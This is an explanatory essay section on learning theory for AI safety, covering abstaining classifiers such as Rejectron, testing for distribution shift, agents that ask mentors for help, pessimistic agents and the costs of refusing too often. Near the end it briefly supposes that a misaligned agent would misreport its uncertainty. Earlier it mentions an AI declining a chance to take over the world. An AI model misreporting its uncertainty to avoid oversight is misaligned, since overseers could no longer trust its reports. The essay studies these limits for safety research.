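Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of verification. If verifying alignment means proving it by excluding every alternative that fits the evidence, then Arvan is right that testing cannot do it. Testing cannot prove that a bridge is safe in this sense either. Even Intel's proof covered only the design of the divider, and a particular chip can still have a manufacturing fault.

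High confidence requires only that the remaining alternatives be improbable. Carlsmith has this kind of confidence in Bob. Arvan's argument would rule it out for AI only if the number of misaligned functions determined their probability, which it does not. To reach high confidence, developers still need evidence about what training tends to produce. They can infer little from good behaviour alone when the new condition was rare or absent in training, as the formal limits on prediction show.

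The tolerable level of risk depends on how bad a failure would be and how many chances there are for one. A pet door that admits the wrong animal once in a hundred visits may be good enough. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, a failure rate of one in a million means about a 1 per cent chance of at least one failure over 10,000 independent opportunities. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, developers would need about 3 million successes and no failures on randomly chosen deployment cases. They can't run that test because they can't safely include the cases that matter.

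In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares AIs with alien motivations to image classifiers. Classifiers make mistakes no person would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even outside their training distribution. He thinks an AI with alien motivations might also be reliable enough. The comparison is encouraging about ordinary shifts, but developers learned how reliable classifiers were by using them and correcting their failures.

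Carlsmith also suspects that it may not be very hard to reach the point of trusting an AI of roughly human ability more than a person to turn down a chance to take over the world. He adds that this is not the standard that ultimately matters, since few people would want to give anyone that chance.

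## What can a learner do when its evidence leaves the answer open?

When a classifier receives its first photo with a yellow pixel and cannot tell whether the correct rule is "dog" or "dog XOR yellow pixel", it can decline to answer, ask someone, or keep both rules until a label eliminates one. These methods need assumptions too, but often weaker ones. In several of them, the correct rule only has to be among the candidates, and the learner does not have to prefer it from the start.

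### Declining to answer

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs, and may refuse to classify any input it chooses. The deployment inputs can be anything, even inputs chosen by an adversary who knows how the learner works. The main result assumes only that the correct rule stays the same between training and deployment and belongs to the learner's hypothesis class.

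The Rejectron algorithm first finds a rule h that fits all the training examples. It then searches the class for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs. If it finds one, the learner abstains on every input where the two rules disagree, and the algorithm repeats the search on the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than a share ε of the original deployment inputs, so the search ends after at most 1/ε rounds.

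When it ends, h is wrong about at most a share ε of the batch. The correct rule is itself in the class and fits the training examples, so if h made more mistakes than that, the search would have found the correct rule and continued. The learner also refuses few familiar inputs. It never refuses a training example, because all the rules it compares agree on those, and a new input from the training distribution is usually no different. For a class with VC dimension d, n training examples and n deployment inputs, the share of familiar inputs refused is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

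(2d·log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

Lowering the limit on mistakes therefore raises the limit on refusals. The table gives the bound for d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01.

| Mistakes allowed in the deployment batch | Familiar inputs refused, at most about |
|---|---|
| 1% | 35.2% |
| 5% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 3.5% |

If the two limits are equal, they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving both takes about four times as much data. When the distribution doesn't change, the error limit shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no learner can avoid the slower 1/√n rate.

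The theorem sets no fixed limit on refusals at deployment, and no such limit is possible in the red-pixel example. If the class contains both "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel", Rejectron refuses every photo from the second camera, because the two rules disagree about all of them. It makes no mistakes on these photos, but it is useless for that camera. If yellow pixels had appeared in 5 per cent of training photos and half of deployment photos, with the photos otherwise alike, the refusal rate at deployment could be at most ten times the rate on familiar inputs.

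The learner needs the whole batch before it decides which inputs to refuse, because some problems are visible only in a group. An adversary who finds one photo that the classifier gets wrong can submit thousands of near-copies, each of which looks ordinary on its own. A new disease might produce many scans that look normal individually but form a suspicious cluster.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwriting. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then tested them on a mix of ordinary letters and near-copies of letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without looking at the deployment batch, failed on the near-copies. A simple version of their own approach, which trains a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs, had a low error rate and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet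 did well when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters, with an error rate of 0.81 per cent, though it also refused 21 per cent of ordinary lower-case letters.

### Testing the new data as a whole

A hospital that wants to know whether to install a diagnostic program may need one answer about all its patients. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe a learner that either rejects the whole deployment batch or accepts it and supplies a rule. The learner must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

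- If it accepts, the rule's error rate at deployment is at most ε.
- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could meet the first by rejecting everything.

One way to build such a test is to measure how many deployment inputs fall where the training data leave the answer open. Suppose the pet door should admit animals above a certain weight, which the learner has to work out from examples. In those examples, the heaviest animal that should stay outside weighed 8.0 kg and the lightest that should come in weighed 8.2 kg, so the answer is open only for animals between these weights. If 3 of the 1,000 animals in a new neighbourhood fall in this gap, any cut-off within it makes at most 3 mistakes, and the learner can accept. It can do so even if the other 997 are all very large dogs, because the training and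 deployment distributions do not have to match.

With many features, the uncertain region can be hard to find or too large to be useful. Another test checks whether the training and deployment inputs have matching averages, both of each feature and of products of several features. If low-degree polynomials approximate the correct rule closely enough from above and below, matching averages are sufficient. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree in training must also nearly agree at deployment. However, the number of averages grows quickly as the products include more features. A hundred features have 161,700 products of three different features and about 75 million of five.

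For some classes of rules, learning with a test for shift takes far longer than learning without one. In one such class, switching a feature from "no" to "yes" can never change the answer from 1 to 0. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for this class and a certain training distribution, a learner that tests for shift needs time exponential in the number of features d. Known algorithms without a test need time exponential in roughly √d.

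In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues extended the approach to some neural networks, though no one could use their results to certify a large language model. They assume that extreme inputs are very rare in training but assume nothing about the inputs at deployment. They do need some limit on the size of the correct outputs at deployment, which they prove is necessary. The guaranteed running time is shortest for networks with one hidden layer and can grow steeply with more layers.

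*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a batch is not much easier than deciding which individual inputs to refuse when nothing is known about either distribution. The proof converts a learner that accepts or rejects whole batches into one that can refuse individual inputs. When the original learner rejects a batch, it has detected some difference from the training inputs. That difference gives a weak test for single inputs, which can be used repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. The new learner refuses inputs in regions that contain almost only deployment inputs. In other regions, the original learner accepts, so its answers are reliable.

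Refusing individual inputs efficiently is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Because of this equivalence, the same is true of testing a batch. However, Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for flat boundaries when the learner can request labels for inputs of its choosing before it sees the deployment batch.

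A learner cannot detect every kind of failure from unlabelled inputs. On the street with 1,000 houses, the even-numbered houses look just like the odd-numbered ones, so a test may accept them. If the odd-numbered houses stayed dry and the even-numbered ones flooded, the accepted rule may be wrong about every house in the batch. The guarantee allows an error proportional to λ, the lowest total error, training plus test, that any one rule available to the learner can achieve. Here λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues prove that no such learner can avoid this dependence on λ.

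### Asking when mistakes are permanent

An agent may not be able to learn from a mistake that ends the task or kills a patient. Plaut illustrates this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* with a choice between two unlabelled actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to 0 forever. Most learning algorithms with guarantees work by trying everything, but here a wrong first try can't be undone. Without further information, no algorithm can reliably choose well.

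Plaut and his co-authors add a mentor, who shows the agent what to do when it asks. They also assume "local generalization", meaning that knowledge about one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably the further apart the situations are. Their agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks for help when it is far from anything it has experienced. Over T steps, both the number of requests and the regret (how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's) grow more slowly than T, even if some mistakes are permanent. For example, if requests grew in proportion to √T, there might be 100 in the first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in the first million, a drop from 1 per cent of steps to 0.1 per cent.

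The proof requires the agent to have the right measure of distance between situations and to compute it perfectly. If distance means the number of pixels that differ, a photo of a cat with a yellow corner is very close to the same photo with a red corner, so the agent treats the photo as familiar and does not ask. That is fine if the correct rule is "dog", but "dog XOR yellow pixel" would give the two photos opposite answers, which violates local generalization. Choosing a measure of distance therefore means choosing which rule to trust, much as choosing between "green" and "grue" determines what to expect of emeralds.

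Plaut also reports a theorem, proved with Sarah Liaw, for agents without a mentor. The agent has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it can follow that policy or take a safe action with a reward of 0. The policy's reward may be very negative in unfamiliar situations, but it cannot fall suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose the reward is 1 in the most familiar situation and can drop by at most 2 for each unit of distance. The policy is then safe up to a distance of 0.5, and at 0.6 the expected loss is at most 0.2. The agent can therefore try the policy a little beyond the safe region, where the expected loss is small, and learn how far it works. Its regret, now measured against the best possible policy, again grows more slowly than the number of steps. The theorem assumes that situations arrive independently from one distribution, so the guarantee would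 not hold if the distribution shifted again during deployment.

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a pessimistic agent. It builds a set of possible world models, adding the most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level. It then judges each policy by the lowest reward that any model in the set predicts. A robot of this kind that learned to make coffee on a clear table might later find a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether people would mind a broken vase, welcome it or not care. If the robot's set includes a model in which they mind, and going round the vase loses little reward, it goes round.

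Pessimism could also stop an agent from ever trying anything, so Cohen and Hutter let their agent defer to a mentor. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Given an assumption about its class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is also unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before, even one that nobody thought to forbid. The agent is idealised, and nobody has the computing power to run it in a realistic environment.

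### Keeping several rules

Rejectron looks for rules that disagree on new inputs so that the learner can refuse those inputs. In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed using such disagreement to identify the right rule. Their method trains several predictors to fit the labelled data while giving answers that are as unrelated as possible on unlabelled deployment inputs. A person then uses a few extra labels to choose among the predictors.

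Suppose half the unlabelled photos have a yellow pixel, and half the photos show dogs, both among those with the pixel and among those without it. The rules "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel" then disagree on the yellow-pixel photos, which are half the total, so knowing one rule's answer doesn't help anyone guess the other's. The method favours pairs like this. If a person correctly labels one yellow-pixel photo, that label eliminates one of the two rules. With 16 candidate rules, four labels are enough if each eliminates half of the rules that remain.

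A set of predictors trained to differ may still leave out the intended rule. One of two dog classifiers might rely on the animal's collar and the other on the background, and extra labels could not then select a correct classifier because neither has learned to recognise dogs. The method also needs unlabelled inputs on which the rules differ, so it cannot prepare a classifier for a camera whose photos nobody has collected.

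Stuart Armstrong has proposed a similar way to extend an AI's goals, which he calls value extrapolation. A CoinRun agent built this way would keep both "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" as possible goals, and would ask for guidance on a level where they conflict. A developer can often say which goal was meant without creating the situation or letting the agent act, so this could help with inputs that are too dangerous to test. But the agent must represent the right alternatives and describe the situation accurately, and the developer must be able to judge the answer.

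### Noticing that a case is new

All these methods depend on recognising when a case is unfamiliar in a way that matters, which must also be inferred from limited data. A detector that reacted to every difference from its training photos would reject nearly every new photo.

In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when a learner trained only on examples of known kinds can learn to classify inputs of those kinds and flag inputs of unknown kinds, whatever distribution the unknown ones come from. They proved that this is impossible in several settings, including ones where known and unknown inputs can overlap. The reason is similar to Zhao's argument about two worlds. Suppose a classifier has learned about cats and dogs, and some dogs look just like foxes. If most animals with that appearance are foxes in deployment, it is best to flag them, but if they are all dogs, it is best to answer. The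 training examples are the same in both cases, so the classifier cannot learn from them which to do.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, it is learnable when known and unknown inputs never overlap, there are only finitely many possible inputs, and the learner's class of rules is rich enough. Rejectron has evidence that their learner lacks, because it also uses unlabelled inputs from deployment, but its hypothesis class still determines which differences matter. If the class contains no rule that uses the corner pixel, Rejectron answers the yellow-pixel photos rather than abstaining. A cautious learner therefore still needs an inductive bias, although it can remain undecided between rules that its bias permits.

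Detection has been difficult in practice too. Plaut describes experiments in which a CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always on the right, could hand control to an expert for the rest of a level. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask for help by the average reward the agent earned at each rate of asking. Some established novelty detectors, including one based on disagreement among several networks, did no better than choosing at random at the start of each level. They may fail because moving a small coin changes the image very little.

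Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when it did not give any action a high probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step. The second method works because an agent running towards the wrong goal stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask. This helps only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, help might come too late. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

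The probabilities that a language model gives its answers are some indication of which ones are right. In a 2025 study, Plaut and his co-authors gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer. A model is calibrated if answers to which it gives 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. Chat models were poorly calibrated, and more capable ones were no better. But correct answers tended to have higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A model that always gave 90 per cent to right answers and 80 per cent to wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but a developer could still catch every mistake by rejecting answers below 85 per cent. However, choosing that cut-off requires labelled answers, and the right cut-off may change in a new environment.

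Another 2025 study from the same group tested language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit, and the third required it to quit in listed situations, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

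| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| the agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| the agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The safety gain was larger for proprietary models, at 0.64 on average. This is encouraging for such an easy change, but Plaut notes that there was no comparison with a prompt that simply told the agent to be safe. The improvement might therefore come from the reminder about safety rather than the option to quit. The tasks also came from a single benchmark, so the result may not carry over to real tools or other kinds of task.

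A capable agent may also have a reason not to ask. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He wants training to produce agents that are uncertain about their objective, which would give them a reason to ask, and he does not offer his approach as a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. Developers must again infer from limited evidence whether training has succeeded.

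### The price of refusing too often

How often a learner should refuse to answer depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a mistake. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a refusal, the learner should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10 per cent. Suppose two equally probable rules give different answers for a yellow pixel. Either answer then has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, so the learner should refuse. If a refusal were more than half as bad as a mistake, it should guess instead.

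When a program refers unfamiliar scans to doctors, false alarms can take up most of the doctors' available time. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 per cent of the unfamiliar scans and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Among 100,000 scans, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. Checking all 5,090 flagged scans would use up much of the time the program was supposed to save, and doctors who get used to false alarms may miss the real ones.

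Plaut acknowledges that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor is responsible for many agents. He argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to do so anyway. An agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. The pet door can stay shut, but a self-driving car cannot simply stop on a motorway.

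A learner may also refuse to answer for some groups more often than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial programs that classified gender from photos and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training photos showed mostly light-skinned people. A learner that refused unfamiliar faces would make fewer mistakes about people with dark skin but would deny them the service more often. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.
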